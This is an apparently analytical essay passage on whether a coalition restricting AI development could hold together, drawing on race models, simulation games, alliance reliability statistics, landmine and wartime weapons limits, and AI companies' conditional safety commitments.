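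In a short race, the prize matters far more than the earnings along the way. Two careless developers share the prize sooner than two careful ones would, but only if they avoid a disaster, so they do worse on average than two careful ones when *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*. A careless developer paired with a careful one takes the whole prize, and this advantage makes carelessness spread through the population unless *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). If careless developers are 1.5 times as fast, these limits are 0.33 and 0.78. When *p* is between them, developers become careless even though they would all be better off being careful.

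In a long race, when the prize is far away, developers care more about their income in each round, and a careless developer may lose that round's income if others catch it. Carelessness then becomes rare if the risk of disaster or of getting caught is high enough. Members may therefore be more tempted to loosen their restrictions as they come to believe that decisive AI is near, even if nothing else changes.

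In many repeated games, players can sustain cooperation by copying each other's last move. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, find that this doesn't make the AI race they model any safer. A developer that responds to a rival's carelessness by becoming careless in the next round is already behind, so the rival wins the race.

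A sanction that slows the careless developer during the race can do better. In one version, the careful developer gives up as much speed as it takes from the careless one. If the sanction is strong enough to stop the careless developer, developers end up careful throughout the range where they would all be better off careful but would otherwise become careless. But the careful developer also stops or goes backwards, so in practice the sanction would force both sides to halt and nobody would finish the race.

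These models treat every developer as equally connected to all the others. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) modelled the same race on networks. Regular grids, where everyone has the same number of neighbours, changed the results very little. Carelessness became much rarer when a few developers had far more connections than the rest. This is mildly encouraging for a coalition built around the United States, since persuading a few central members might influence many others. However, the simulated networks had at least 100 participants, and a coalition of five governments may behave differently.

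*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) models something closer to a coalition with pooled compute. AI companies form pairs and split evenly the gains from combining their work, including their compute. The chance that an AI is safe rises with the time *τ* spent on safety research before release, according to 1 − *e*^(−*λτ*), where *e* is now the usual mathematical constant and *λ* is the rate of learning. If *λ* is 0.1 a month, six months of research gives a 45 percent chance of safety, and twelve months gives only 70 percent. Because each further month adds less safety, a partner may become more tempted to release early as time passes. The paper also notes that violations are easier to observe when there are few companies, but that partners still have to pay to draw up and verify each deal. Five members with a separate deal between every pair would need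 ten deals.

### Conditions that favour cooperation

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield name five conditions that make cooperation between AI companies more likely. They argue informally, but their conditions fit the compliance formula fairly well.

Shared upside means everyone gains a lot when all cooperate, which raises *v*. Low advantage means a company gains little by cheating while the others cooperate, which lowers *g*. Shared downside means everyone suffers if cooperation collapses, which lowers *w* if expelling a member is likely to start a race.

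The other two conditions are high trust, meaning confidence that the others will cooperate, and low exposure, meaning a company loses little if it cooperates and the others don't. Neither appears in the formula, because the member in the example gains 2 by loosening its restrictions no matter what its partners do. Trust and exposure matter when a member is willing to keep the restrictions but fears being the only one that does.

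### What players did in simulation games

No coalition of this kind has existed, so the closest evidence of how one might break down comes from a role-playing game. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues ran 43 sessions of the game, Intelligence Rising, between September 2020 and July 2024, and describe them in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). Four teams, usually playing the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, choose their actions at the same time and can keep some secret. They compete to build "radically transformative AI", here meaning systems that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did.

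If several teams deploy such an AI, each team rolls dice to determine whether its own system is safe, and one unsafe system is enough to ruin the outcome for everyone.

Players agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly in only a few games. In those games, the facilitator could secretly ask each party whether it would comply, and made cheating harder if the players had put more effort into verification. Usually at least one team with substantial research capacity cheated. In one example from the paper, Microsoft signs a treaty against advancing AI before the safety research is finished, then continues advancing it in secret.

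No team delayed deploying its most advanced AI because of immediate safety concerns, although the facilitators offered that choice in almost every game. Many players knew the dangers well. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Players sometimes paused before reaching the most advanced systems, and those games often ended better.

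This is weak evidence about how governments would behave. The three facilitators designed the game, decided the results of players' actions and wrote up their impressions. They had written records for only 17 of the 43 games, and they don't report how many agreements the players made or what share of them failed. Most players came from Europe and North America and tended to be young and well educated. The game also gave each team its own conditions for winning, and the secret question about compliance may have given players the idea of cheating.

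Theory also predicts that players who know they are on the game's last turn will cheat, even if they cooperated before, because they have no later punishment to fear. A real coalition could face a similar problem if its members came to believe that one more advance would decide the outcome, but they would be less sure than the players of when the end was coming.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues also observed that agreements often suffered when the American presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican. A change of government can alter a member's patience and how much it values the coalition. The finding depends on how the players, who were mostly Western, imagined such a president, and the facilitators say that even American players found it hard to switch between the parties.

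Language models could play many more games at little cost, but they may not behave like people. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) puts them in a playable version of Han's race, where a safe move advances a company by 1 and an unsafe one by 1.5. The race has a 20 percent chance of ending after each round from the fifth onwards. Compared with human players, the models adopted extreme policies and showed less variety. We might therefore learn more about the language models than about governments from a thousand simulated coalitions.

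### Temptation or mistrust

Some researchers think this approach wrongly treats the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither cheated than if both did. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes this common view. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that states that put survival first face a trust dilemma instead, in which each would rather show restraint as long as the other does too. Economists often call this a stag hunt, after hunters who catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare.

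The same coalition may face both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, classes races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts. A coalition that restricts its AI asks members to hold back capability by adopting safe practices, so this classification alone doesn't show which game they are in.

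Whether a member gains by loosening its restrictions depends partly on how much it fears a catastrophe. In the five-member example, loosening brings a member 3 a month. A member that expects to lose 100 in a catastrophe gains by loosening, because its expected loss rises by only 1 a month. If it expects to lose more than 300, its expected loss rises by more than 3 a month, and it complies without any threat. The objection is right so far, and 300 isn't an especially high threshold for an event that might kill a country's whole population.

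But this result depends on the risks adding up, so that each careless member creates a new danger. Suppose instead that safety is a pure weakest-link good, like the dike, so that a second careless member adds no danger. A member that stands to lose 400 then has an expected loss of 4 if it loosens first, which is more than the 3 it gains, so it has no reason to loosen. If another member has already loosened, it gains the full 3 by loosening too.

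Such a member keeps the restrictions if it thinks there is at least a 75 percent chance that all its partners are complying. If it has four partners who decide independently, it has to be about 93 percent confident that each one is complying. A member that fears a greater loss needs less confidence, but even one that expects to lose 1,000 has to be about 74 percent confident in each of four partners. A larger coalition has more compute, but each member also has to trust more partners.

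Roussel and colleagues calculate when one game becomes the other. Two states each decide once whether to pause or to race towards superintelligence. If a racing state wins, the risk of catastrophe is 15 percent, a figure the paper bases on expert surveys. Which game the states face depends mainly on how bad losing control of the AI would be, measured in multiples of the value of winning safely. For two equally capable states, the paper's formulas give the following thresholds.

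| Assumptions | Both race | Each pauses if it expects the other to | Both pause regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little technical uncertainty | Cost below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | Above 2.2 |
| Smaller prize for winning, little uncertainty | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | Above 5.9 |

The middle column shows the trust dilemma, which covers a wide range under the first set of assumptions. A government that regards loss of control as five times as bad as winning is good would be happy to pause, but could still race because it doesn't trust the other side to pause.

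In the model, if one state has a clear lead, with an 88 percent chance of winning when both make the same choice, the leader pauses and the follower races at costs from about 1.4 to 3.6. The leader will probably win anyway, so it has little reason to take the risk, while the follower has its best chance of winning when the leader pauses. In a coalition dominated by the United States, a partner that is far behind might therefore be more tempted than the United States to loosen its restrictions. That depends on how much the partner values coming first, since a close ally may not mind much if the United States wins.

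This preprint covers only two states and a single decision, and its authors expect more players to leave less room for restraint. They argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful, citing open letters, new safety institutes and opinion polls, including a 2023 survey in which 61 percent of Americans said that AI threatens humanity. This evidence shows concern, but not how governments weigh a catastrophe against the benefits of winning, which the thresholds measure.

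Other recent models also make the result depend on beliefs about risk. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding cumulative existential risks to a race model could create conditions for cooperation. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, also includes states' beliefs about the costs and about when the technology will arrive. Roussel and colleagues credit it with combining the prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma in one model.

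The objection is only partly reassuring for a coalition. Its members won't all be equally afraid, and under a weakest-link rule the least frightened member can undo the caution of the rest. Members that want to comply also need to see that their partners are complying, so quick detection matters nearly as much for reassuring them as for deterring members that want to cheat.

The trust dilemma between members leaves out the coalition's unrestricted rival. If that rival is the weakest link, even a very frightened member may conclude that its own restrictions protect nobody, unless the coalition can use its lead to hold the rival back.

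## How states under threat have treated alliances and agreed weapon limits

Most alliances exist because their members fear the same rival, so a dangerous rival could hold a coalition together as well as break it. Members of a coalition that restricts its AI promise to help one another and to keep their own AI within limits that the rival ignores. States have made both kinds of promise before, usually in separate agreements, and how well they kept them has varied considerably.

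### Abandonment and entrapment

Glenn Snyder (1984), in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, described two fears that pull an ally in opposite directions. Abandonment means a partner fails to help when the ally needs it, whether the partner changes sides, leaves the alliance or stays out of the conflict. Entrapment means a partner drags the ally into a conflict over interests the ally doesn't share, or shares only in part. Snyder credits both concepts to Michael Mandelbaum.

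A state in an alliance may fear that its partner will abandon it or draw it into a conflict (entrapment), and easing one fear tends to make the other worse. If the state promises more support, its partner has more reason to stand by it but can also take bigger risks. If the state holds back to avoid trouble, its partner may decide that it isn't worth defending. In an essay for the Heritage Foundation, an American think tank, Martin Murphy calls Germany and Austria-Hungary perhaps the most famous example of entrapment. In 1914, Germany's encouragement made Austria-Hungary feel safe making humiliating demands of Serbia, even though Russia backed Serbia.

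A state's dealings with its allies also affect its dealings with its rival. Snyder notes that a firm promise to an ally deters the opponent, but a vague one gives the state more control over the ally. Before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, understood that Germany felt encircled. He could do little to reassure it, because he feared that France and Russia would abandon Britain if he tried. A coalition member that tried to negotiate an AI slowdown with the unrestricted rival could alarm its partners in the same way.

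Bargaining power within an alliance depends on which member needs the other more. France strengthened its alliance with Russia by promising more itself, but it got Britain to make the firmer commitment in their partnership. According to Snyder, this was because France needed Russia more than Russia needed France, while Britain needed France more than France needed Britain.

A small country might keep its AI restricted and rely on American systems for protection, for instance from cyberattacks by a rival's AI. The United States could abandon the country by keeping the best defences for itself or by making a separate deal with the rival. It could also entrap the country by loosening its own restrictions to stay ahead, which would expose the country to dangers from AI it doesn't control.

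The small country can make Washington less likely to abandon it by handing over more of its chips and backing Washington in every dispute, but then it has little left to bargain with when Washington wants to relax the restrictions. It can instead keep some chips outside the pool and insist on approving any change, but Washington may then see less reason to protect it.

In one way, entrapment by AI is worse than entrapment in a war. An ally can sometimes stay out of its partner's war by breaking its promise, but a global catastrophe caused by a partner's AI would also harm a country that had left the coalition. Leaving therefore offers less safety than leaving an ordinary alliance, so a worried member has more reason to stay and argue.

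Coalition members may disagree about what counts as disloyalty. *Reliability and Alliance Politics*, a dissertation on America's alliances in Asia, finds that allies who feared entrapment tried to restrain the United States, and that some welcomed or even encouraged its disloyalty to another ally. If the United States loosened its AI restrictions, a member near the rival might be relieved that American AI was getting stronger, while a member further away might see only the added danger.

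### What a greater threat does

A growing threat raises what a member gains by loosening, as in the five-member example, but it also makes protection more valuable, so the member would lose more if expelled. Under the compliance condition, with the same patience and a detection time of six months, a member complies as long as the advantage of staying over leaving is at least 0.36 times the net gain from loosening.

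In the base case, membership is worth 1 more than leaving, and loosening the restrictions brings a net gain of 2 a month. The ratio of the first number to the second is 0.5, so the member complies. If a crisis doubles both numbers, the ratio stays the same and the member still complies. But if the crisis doubles the value of membership to 2 and triples the gain from loosening to 6, the ratio falls to 0.33 and the member loosens its restrictions, even though it values the alliance more than before.

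A member in a crisis also has to judge how likely its allies are to help. Suppose their protection is worth 3 a month if they provide it, membership has no other benefit, and loosening the restrictions brings a net gain of 4. If loosening is detected after six months, the member complies only if it thinks the chance of help is at least 48 percent. If detection takes twelve months, the member won't comply even if it is certain of help.

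Doubt about allies is especially damaging for a member that has kept its AI restricted, because it gave up some capability on the understanding that others would cover the gap. A country that had built its own defences could at least fall back on them. *International reputation and alliance portfolios* examines why states ever sign treaties with unreliable partners, given the risk of abandonment. Signing is even harder to explain when a country has to partly disarm before its partners have proved reliable.

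### How often allies keep their promises in war

*Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (Leeds, Long and Mitchell 2000) found that allies did what their treaties required 74.5 percent of the time. Early statistical studies had suggested that a state at war could expect its allies to join it only about a quarter of the time, but many treaties don't require members to join every war. Some apply only to certain enemies or regions, and others don't require members to fight at all.

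That figure covers wars from 1816 to the end of the Second World War. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018) used the same approach but extended the data to 2003, and the rate fell to 50 percent. *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm 2023), a report for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, examines why the results differ and how much they mean.

Both studies count one case for each treaty that a war triggers. An ally honours its commitment by fighting alongside its partner or staying neutral, whichever it promised. It violates the commitment by failing to send promised help or by fighting against its partner. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann count a state as joining a war if it sends at least 1,000 troops or loses at least 100 people in battle.

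| Estimate | Period | Commitments honoured |
|---|---|---|
| Early studies | Mostly 19th and 20th centuries | About 25% |
| Leeds and colleagues | 1816 to the Second World War | 74.5% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, all types of alliance | 1816–2003 | 50% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, defence pacts only | 1816–2003 | 41% |

Most of the difference comes from the period after 1945. Storm's figures for defence pacts fit a total of 102 cases, and allies honoured the pact in 42 of them. They did so in 36 of 59 cases (61 percent) before 1945, but in only 6 of 43 (14 percent) from 1945 onwards. The type of promise also matters, because the 74.5 percent includes promises not to attack a partner, which are presumably easier to keep than promises to fight for one.

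Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025) give a newer and more encouraging estimate in *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* They find that allies fulfilled about two thirds of the alliances invoked in wars over two centuries. They find lower reliability after the Second World War, particularly in alliances with many members. A few closely related cases account for the low figure in those alliances.

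How often the United States has violated its alliances since the Second World War depends on how a violation is defined. According to Storm, the United States faced five tests of its alliances between 1945 and 2003 and failed all of them. Two of the five come from the 1969 Football War between Honduras and El Salvador, both of which the United States had promised to defend. Another is the 1958 Taiwan Strait crisis, in which American warships escorted Taiwanese convoys to islands under Chinese bombardment. Storm counts this case as a violation because the United States didn't enter the fighting.

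The data also leave out the attacks of 11 September 2001, because a terrorist group carried them out, not a state. NATO has invoked Article 5, its promise of collective defence, only once, in response to those attacks.

Vague treaty wording adds to the difficulty. Most of America's bilateral defence treaties require each party to "act to meet the common danger" according to its own constitution, without specifying how, when or on what scale. If an AI coalition promised help in such terms, its members wouldn't know whether the others would abandon them. Restrictions on AI need even more precise wording, because members can't identify a breach if they never agreed what the limit was.

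#### Why weak alliances appear more often

These studies include an alliance only if a war tests it, and rivals are more likely to attack a country whose allies look unreliable. An alliance that deters every attack never appears in the data, even though it may be the most reliable.

This effect can be large. Suppose that in 80 of 100 alliances, the allies would keep their promises 90 percent of the time, and in the other 20 only 30 percent of the time, for an average of 78 percent. If rivals test only 4 of the strong alliances but 10 of the weak ones, allies in the tested alliances would be expected to keep their promises about 47 percent of the time, although the alliances themselves have not changed.

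This may explain part of the decline since 1945. Storm calculates that wars tested 53 percent of the defence alliances active before then, but only 19 percent of those active between 1945 and 2003. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann themselves point out that effective alliances may be missing from the data. For example, major powers with nuclear weapons appear in it less often than one would expect.

So the low rates probably exaggerate how often a member of a strong alliance should expect abandonment. The same reasoning doesn't apply to safety restrictions. An alliance's promise of help is tested only when someone attacks, and a strong alliance deters attacks. But a member can loosen its restrictions at any time, and a coalition's strength doesn't deter this in the same way.

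#### Which allies break their promises

Leeds (2003), in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, finds that states are more likely to violate an alliance treaty if their power or their way of making policy has changed since they signed it. Major powers and non-democracies also break their commitments more often, which she attributes to the milder consequences they face. IGCC's *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners* disputes the finding about democracies, arguing that strategic circumstances and opportunities to renege matter more than domestic institutions.

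Both accounts are worrying for a compute coalition. The world's stock of AI chips is growing so quickly that the members' relative power could change as much in a few years as it would in decades in a traditional alliance. The largest member would also be a major power.

In the crisis example, a member would keep its restrictions only if it saw at least a 48 percent chance that its allies would help. A government that believed the 74.5 percent estimate would keep them, and one that believed the 41 percent estimate would drop them. No government would apply a historical average so mechanically, but the gap between the estimates shows how much the decision can depend on confidence in allies rather than on the threat.

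### Leaving the landmine ban

The fulfilment rates measure whether states help their allies. The Ottawa Convention of 1997 offers better evidence on whether states keep limits on their own weapons when a threat grows. It bars its parties from using, making, stockpiling or transferring anti-personnel landmines. Russia, China and the United States never joined.

On 18 March 2025, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the convention. They said the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown considerably, and that their forces needed more freedom to choose weapons to defend NATO's eastern flank. They also promised to keep protecting civilians under the laws of war. Finland's government announced a similar plan two weeks later, citing the long-term threat from Russia.

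| Country | Parliamentary vote | Formal notice | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latvia | 16 April 2025 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 8 May 2025 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Estonia | 4 June 2025 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 19 June 2025 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 25 June 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

The gap between the last two columns comes from Article 20 of the convention. A state that wants to leave must explain its reasons to the other parties, the United Nations Security Council and the UN secretary-general. It must then wait six months. If it is in an armed conflict when the six months are up, its withdrawal doesn't take effect until the conflict ends.

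Lithuania had already become the first country to leave another agreement, the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans weapons that scatter many small bombs over a wide area. Its parliament voted to leave in July 2024, and the withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025. The other four countries had never joined the convention.

Ukraine, a party to the Ottawa Convention since the 2000s, couldn't withdraw in the ordinary way because it was already at war. President Zelensky signed a decree on withdrawal on 29 June 2025, and in July Ukraine told the UN that it was suspending the convention's operation. The convention has no provision for suspension. Ukraine argued that Russia, which had never accepted the ban, was using mines on a massive scale and gaining an unfair advantage. The United States had agreed in November 2024 to supply Ukraine with anti-personnel mines, even though the convention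 forbids its parties to acquire them.

Lithuania, Estonia, Latvia and Poland are also NATO's four biggest defence spenders relative to GDP. They contributed more to their alliance and dropped a weapons limit in the same period, for the same reason. A threat can therefore strengthen a state's motives both to support its alliance and to abandon a weapons limit. A coalition that judged its members' loyalty by their contributions would have had no warning from these figures that they might drop the limit.

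But the threat alone didn't determine whether a state left. Norway also borders Russia and stayed in the convention. Its choice may have been easier because its border is only about 200 kilometres long, compared with Finland's 1,340. About 160 countries remain, though most of them face no comparable threat and have given up little by staying.

NATO's protection also didn't depend on the mine ban, and the countries' most important ally, the United States, had never joined it. In terms of the compliance condition, they gained a weapon they considered useful and lost almost nothing except some goodwill. The withdrawals therefore show that countries may abandon a limit if they get no reward for keeping it. A coalition would give its members a stronger reason to keep their AI restrictions if it offered chips or protection only to those that did.

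The five countries did follow the rules for leaving. They debated the decision in public, gave notice and accepted a six-month wait despite bordering Russia. Leaving openly gives partners time to prepare, which secret loosening doesn't. Ukraine's case is less reassuring. The rules barred it from leaving during a war, which was when it most wanted to leave, so it looked for another way out.

### Gas, submarines and bombing in the Second World War

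Between the world wars, governments singled out three methods of warfare as especially inhumane: submarine attacks on merchant ships without regard for the people aboard, the bombing of civilians, and poison gas. *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (Legro 1994) compares how Britain and Germany treated limits on all three. Both countries wanted the limits to hold when the war began, and both considered the forbidden methods militarily significant.

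| Method | Agreed limit | What happened between Britain and Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Submarine attacks on merchant ships | London Protocol of 1936 | Germany had largely dropped the limit by October 1939, Britain by spring 1940 |
| Bombing civilians | Understanding at the start of the war | The limit lasted about nine months |
| Poison gas | Geneva Protocol of 1925 and pledges in 1939 | Neither side used gas against the other |

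The limits on submarine warfare were the first to break down. On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, the German submarine U-30 sank the British passenger liner *Athenia*, killing 112 people. The submarine's captain had strict orders to spare such ships, because Hitler hoped to avoid a wider conflict with Britain and America. The captain said he had mistaken the liner for an armed cruiser, although the evening was clear. Britain took the sinking for a deliberate breach and responded with defensive measures, some of which violated at least the spirit of the agreement. German submariners then cited these measures when they asked for permission to attack freely.

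Three months later the British submarine *Salmon* sighted the German liner *Bremen*. The submarine surfaced and ordered the liner to stop, as the rules required, but a German aircraft drove the submarine off. The *Bremen* was in fact carrying troops, so *Salmon* could lawfully have sunk it without warning.

In the air, Germany held back. It didn't retaliate in kind after British bombers hit Mönchengladbach in May 1940. Hitler reportedly assumed someone had acted rashly or the air force had acted on its own. On the night of 24 August, twelve German bombers missed their targets east of London and bombed the city by mistake, killing four people. The next day Churchill called for retaliation, and about 100 British bombers set out for Berlin.

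Gas also caused many incidents, some far deadlier than the raid on London. In December 1943, German bombs hit an American ship carrying 2,000 mustard-gas bombs in the Italian port of Bari. The raid killed about 1,000 civilians as well as soldiers, many of them through contaminated air and water. The Allies censored the news. When they could no longer keep it secret, they prepared a statement that they wouldn't use gas unless the enemy did first. At Anzio, a German shell released gas from an Allied depot, and the cloud drifted towards the German lines. The Allied commander quickly told his German counterpart that it was an accident, and the German officer believed him.

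The limit on gas weapons held only in part. Japan used gas in China, and Britain chose to ignore the reports. Germany murdered civilians with gas in its extermination camps. But Britain and Germany still refrained from using gas against each other in combat, even as Germany collapsed in 1945.

#### Why one limit held

Legro's explanation is military culture, meaning an armed service's beliefs about the right way to fight. The German submarine force trained its captains to attack merchant ships aggressively, while the British navy favored battleships and thought little of submarines. The Royal Air Force had built its identity around strategic bombing, whereas the German air force mainly supported the army. Neither country's army liked gas. German commanders wanted fast offensives, which gas slowed, and British officers associated it with interfering civilian chemists.

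These beliefs affected how each side interpreted ambiguous events. In 1939 Polish troops defending a bridge used mustard gas, causing several German casualties. The German command correctly assumed that Poland's leaders hadn't ordered it, though Legro thinks this assumption was based more on hope than analysis. An air force that wanted to bomb cities had much less reason to assume that a stray raid on London was unintended.

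Legro tests his cultural explanation against three others in seven situations. By his scoring, culture predicts the outcome every time, while theories based on the chaos of war or on fear of a surprise attack get only two right. But he was scoring his own theory, and all seven situations come from a single war between two countries. It can also be hard to separate a military service's culture from its circumstances.

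Fear of retaliation probably mattered as well. Legro (2000), in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*, says this fear significantly influenced at least Germany's armed forces. Germany also ran short of raw materials, and many of its newest agents weren't in a deliverable form when the war began. The limit on gas may have lasted because several reasons for restraint applied at once.

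The gas case also includes an example of entrapment. In 1942 Stalin feared a German gas attack, and Churchill promised that if Germany used gas against the Soviet Union, the Allies would use it against Germany. This alarmed Britain's military chiefs, because the promise could have drawn Britain into chemical warfare over a Soviet claim that Britain had no means of checking. An AI coalition could create the same problem by agreeing that all members may loosen their restrictions if one member reports that the rival has crossed some line.

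### How far these cases resemble AI

Britain and Germany could both use gas, so each could punish the other for starting. An AI coalition's unrestricted rival has accepted no limits, so it cannot break one in response if a member loosens its restrictions. This makes the coalition more like the Baltic states, which had given up a weapon that Russia kept. Reciprocity could still work among the coalition's own members, but it would put all of them in more danger.

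The usefulness of a forbidden weapon has a fairly direct parallel in AI. Armies that gave up gas still had explosives they preferred, so they lost little. An AI developer's substitute is the same AI with restrictions, so what it loses is the safety tax. A tax of 1 percent would make the restrictions resemble the limit on gas, while a tax of 30 percent would make them more like the submarine rules, which took away the method that German submariners considered their main purpose.

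Organisational culture is likely to make the limits harder to maintain. AI companies exist to build capable systems, and governments adopt AI for defence to gain an advantage. On Legro's account, such organisations would tend to treat an unclear incident as a reason to drop the limits. The AI company employees' joint statement about competitive pressure suggests that the culture isn't uniform. Legro recommends that civilian experts review military plans before a crisis, because those plans quietly narrow leaders' choices once it begins. Coalition members could likewise review one another's plans for responding to a sudden loss of their lead.

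Accidents will probably be harder to judge with AI than with bombers, because a model can break a rule even when everyone in charge wanted it to comply. Anzio suggests that a quick explanation can help even between enemies, but the German officer there had little reason to want a gas war. A partner that already wanted to loosen the restrictions might not accept such an explanation.

The landmine withdrawals are a poor guide to how partners would react if a member loosened its AI restrictions, because mines mostly endanger people where an army lays them. NATO allies could tolerate a Finnish minefield more easily than a member's unrestricted AI, which might endanger them all, so they would have more reason to object to the AI and penalize the member.

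The other large difference is how quickly a member can act once it is free of a restriction. Finland had destroyed about a million mines after joining the convention in 2012, so it would need new ones before it could lay any. A developer that has held back from training a stronger model would likewise need months to train it, but it could almost immediately remove a limit on what an existing model may do. A six-month notice period would therefore protect the partners only if they could check that the departing member kept such limits in the meantime. But a change to an AI model inside a partner's data centre may leave nothing that outsiders can see. Mustard gas, by contrast, leaves burns that doctors can recognise, and twelve German soldiers had them in the summer of 1941, when Germany was deciding whether to believe reports of Soviet gas attacks.

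## How AI developers and governments have treated their own safety commitments

AI developers have also promised to limit themselves, but without a coalition to enforce those promises. A company that drops a safety commitment has no partners who could withhold chips or protection from it. Only its own fear of an accident, or pressure from staff, customers and regulators, can make it keep the commitment. When a company loosens its restrictions under these conditions, we therefore learn less about coalitions than we would if a coalition member did the same, while restraint is more impressive because no partners enforce it.

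### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out how the company handles models with dangerous capabilities, for instance in biological weapons or cyberattacks. A model that reaches the High level needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. Under the April 2025 version, if a rival releases such a model without comparable protection, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require".

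OpenAI may loosen its safeguards in response to a rival only if it rigorously confirms what the rival did, judges that its own change wouldn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, announces the change, and keeps its safeguards stronger than the rival's. If safety depends only on the least careful developer, the condition about overall risk is easy to meet, because a second careless developer adds no danger. If each careless developer adds to the danger, OpenAI should rarely be able to meet that condition, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has.

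The promise to stay above the rival sets a minimum that rises and falls with the rival's safeguards. Suppose safeguards were scored from 0 to 10, with OpenAI at 8 and the rival at 2. The clause would let OpenAI drop to just above 2. Two companies with the same clause couldn't undercut each other, but both could weaken their safeguards if a third company weakened its own.

OpenAI can also loosen its restrictions less visibly. When its safety advisers judge whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, they consider the risk that other companies' models already pose. The framework doesn't apply the four conditions to this step.

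Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism at the time, and The Decoder noted that the new framework came shortly after reports that OpenAI had cut its safety reviews short. However, adding a clause that permits loosening did not itself loosen any restrictions. If OpenAI announces any change, as it has promised, outsiders will find out immediately. In August 2026 the company was rewriting the framework to include stronger monitoring and earlier safeguards, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

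Anthropic had committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next capability level (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). It dropped that commitment in February 2026, in the third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The new version still contains recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

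An appendix replaces the old promise with commitments that depend on competitors. They apply to highly capable models.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic clearly leads | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
| All close competitors have strong safety measures | Match or exceed them, and delay until it can |
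| One competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| The race is close and at least one competitor is careless | No delay required |

The last row is an inference, because the appendix doesn't cover that situation. Yet that is the situation a coalition with restricted AI has to survive, since its rival is careless by definition and may be catching up. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but a partner can't rely on that as it could on a promise to pause. The July version of the policy keeps the appendix.

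*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by one of the people responsible for the change, argues that the old promise was never as firm as it looked. Earlier versions of the policy had warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. The post concedes that readers could easily think Anthropic had bound itself to pause alone, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

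Among the companies, this is the clearest case of loosening a safety commitment under competition. Anthropic did it openly, gave competition as the reason, and conceded that it was acting before any careless rival had forced the choice. But it loosened a promise about future models, not the protections on existing ones. It still commits to maintaining or improving its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse whatever other companies do.

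In the same policy, Anthropic recommends security strong enough to stop the most capable thieves from stealing a model, but says developers under a credible common regime needn't treat one another as such threats. A coalition that its members trusted could therefore slightly lower their safety tax.

### Calls to slow down together

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) contrasts this with a 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group, asked all developers to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed the letter, but no developer paused.

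*Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 statement by AI company employees, had more support from company leaders. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it as companies within hours, according to Fortune (2026). But *Pacing the Frontier* only asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing all frontier AI development, and its signatories didn't promise to slow down themselves.

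In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators, outside experts with access much like an employee's. Next, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step straight away. Amodei thought that slowing down might give safety work another year or two before models reached critical levels of capability.

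Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him within a day. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin thinks the companies see themselves in a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. Both were preparing to go public at valuations of more than a trillion dollars, and AI shares fell that week.

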